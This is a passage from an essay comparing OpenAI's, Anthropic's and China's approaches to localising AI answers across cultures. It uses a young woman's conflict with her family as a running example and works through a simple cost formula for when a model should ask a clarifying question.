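OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets a clearer limit by allowing localisation to change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the response must indicate what kind of information is missing and why. These commitments cover products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A shorter list of "red lines" rules out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance in every deployment, including those for governments.

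The limit on changing facts works well for questions about history or medicine. It is less helpful for the young woman's question, which is mostly about values, and OpenAI also wants locally relevant AI to reflect "cultural norms and values". A localised model could give her accurate information about universities and still tend to tell her to obey.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, relies more on the model's judgment. Anthropic accepts that what is appropriate on political, religious and other controversial subjects may vary across regions and cultures. A few prohibitions never vary, such as the ban on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. In most other cases, the model should weigh values that include personal autonomy, equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups, without a fixed ranking. All three matter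 in the young woman's case, and they mostly favour leaving the decision to her.

Askell and Carlsmith do not want the model's ethics to depend on its surroundings. They hope it will follow a universal ethics if one exists, and otherwise whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would reach as they developed. They also explain how a model can discuss a practice honestly without endorsing it. It can say what a tarot card means without claiming that tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot. Similarly, it could tell the young woman what her community expects of a daughter without presenting this as its own advice.

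Both companies still write the rules themselves. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with its Model Spec. It changed some rules in response to their disagreements. This is better than guessing what people think, but a sample of that size includes only a handful of people from most countries.

Government rules can be based on the state's values instead of the user's. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that undermines national unity or social stability. They also require providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex, which could help the young woman.

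The main difference is that the companies let users and businesses adjust many of the model's defaults, whereas the Chinese measures apply the same official values to everyone, including minorities who may not share them. The objection about governments describes this situation. Because OpenAI makes an exception for legal compliance, similar laws elsewhere could restrict what ChatGPT tells people, although under its disclosure rule, they would at least know that something was missing.

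### Asking the user or stating an assumption

Because so many people use the same model, Anthropic suggests treating an answer as a policy and imagining 1,000 users who send the same message. If 1,000 young women described this conflict, some would want help persuading their parents, others would want reassurance that staying is acceptable, and a few might be in danger if they refused. An answer based on a guess about their culture would not suit them all.

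Whether to ask first depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model guesses the user's situation correctly. If a suitable answer is worth 1, an unsuitable one costs c and having to answer a question costs k, guessing is worth p − (1 − p)c on average and asking is worth 1 − k. Asking is therefore better when

k < (1 − p)(1 + c).

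Let p be 0.8, about what the best models achieved after one hint about a user's background, and let k be 0.3. If the harm from a mistake about the dinner is 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.25, which is less than k, so the model should answer. If the harm from a mistake about the young woman's future is 5, the right-hand side is 1.2, which is more than k, so it should ask. The harm values are invented, but the conclusion for her holds unless a question is very burdensome or the model is almost certain of her situation.

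For small matters, stating an assumption is often the best choice. A short statement such as "I'm assuming the dinner is in India" lets the user correct a wrong guess without having to answer a question first. This works less well when the user might act on the answer before noticing the mistake. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, lists stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions among the 2025 rules. Anthropic also wants its model to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but warns against unnecessary questions during simple tasks.

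The model's choice of questions also matters. If it asked the young woman about her culture, she might name a country or a religion, which would not show what she wants. It would be more useful to ask whether she hopes to persuade her parents or is thinking of going without their consent, whether she depends on them for money, and whether she would be safe if she refused. The model can set out the main options in the same message, so that the reply is useful even if she prefers not to answer.
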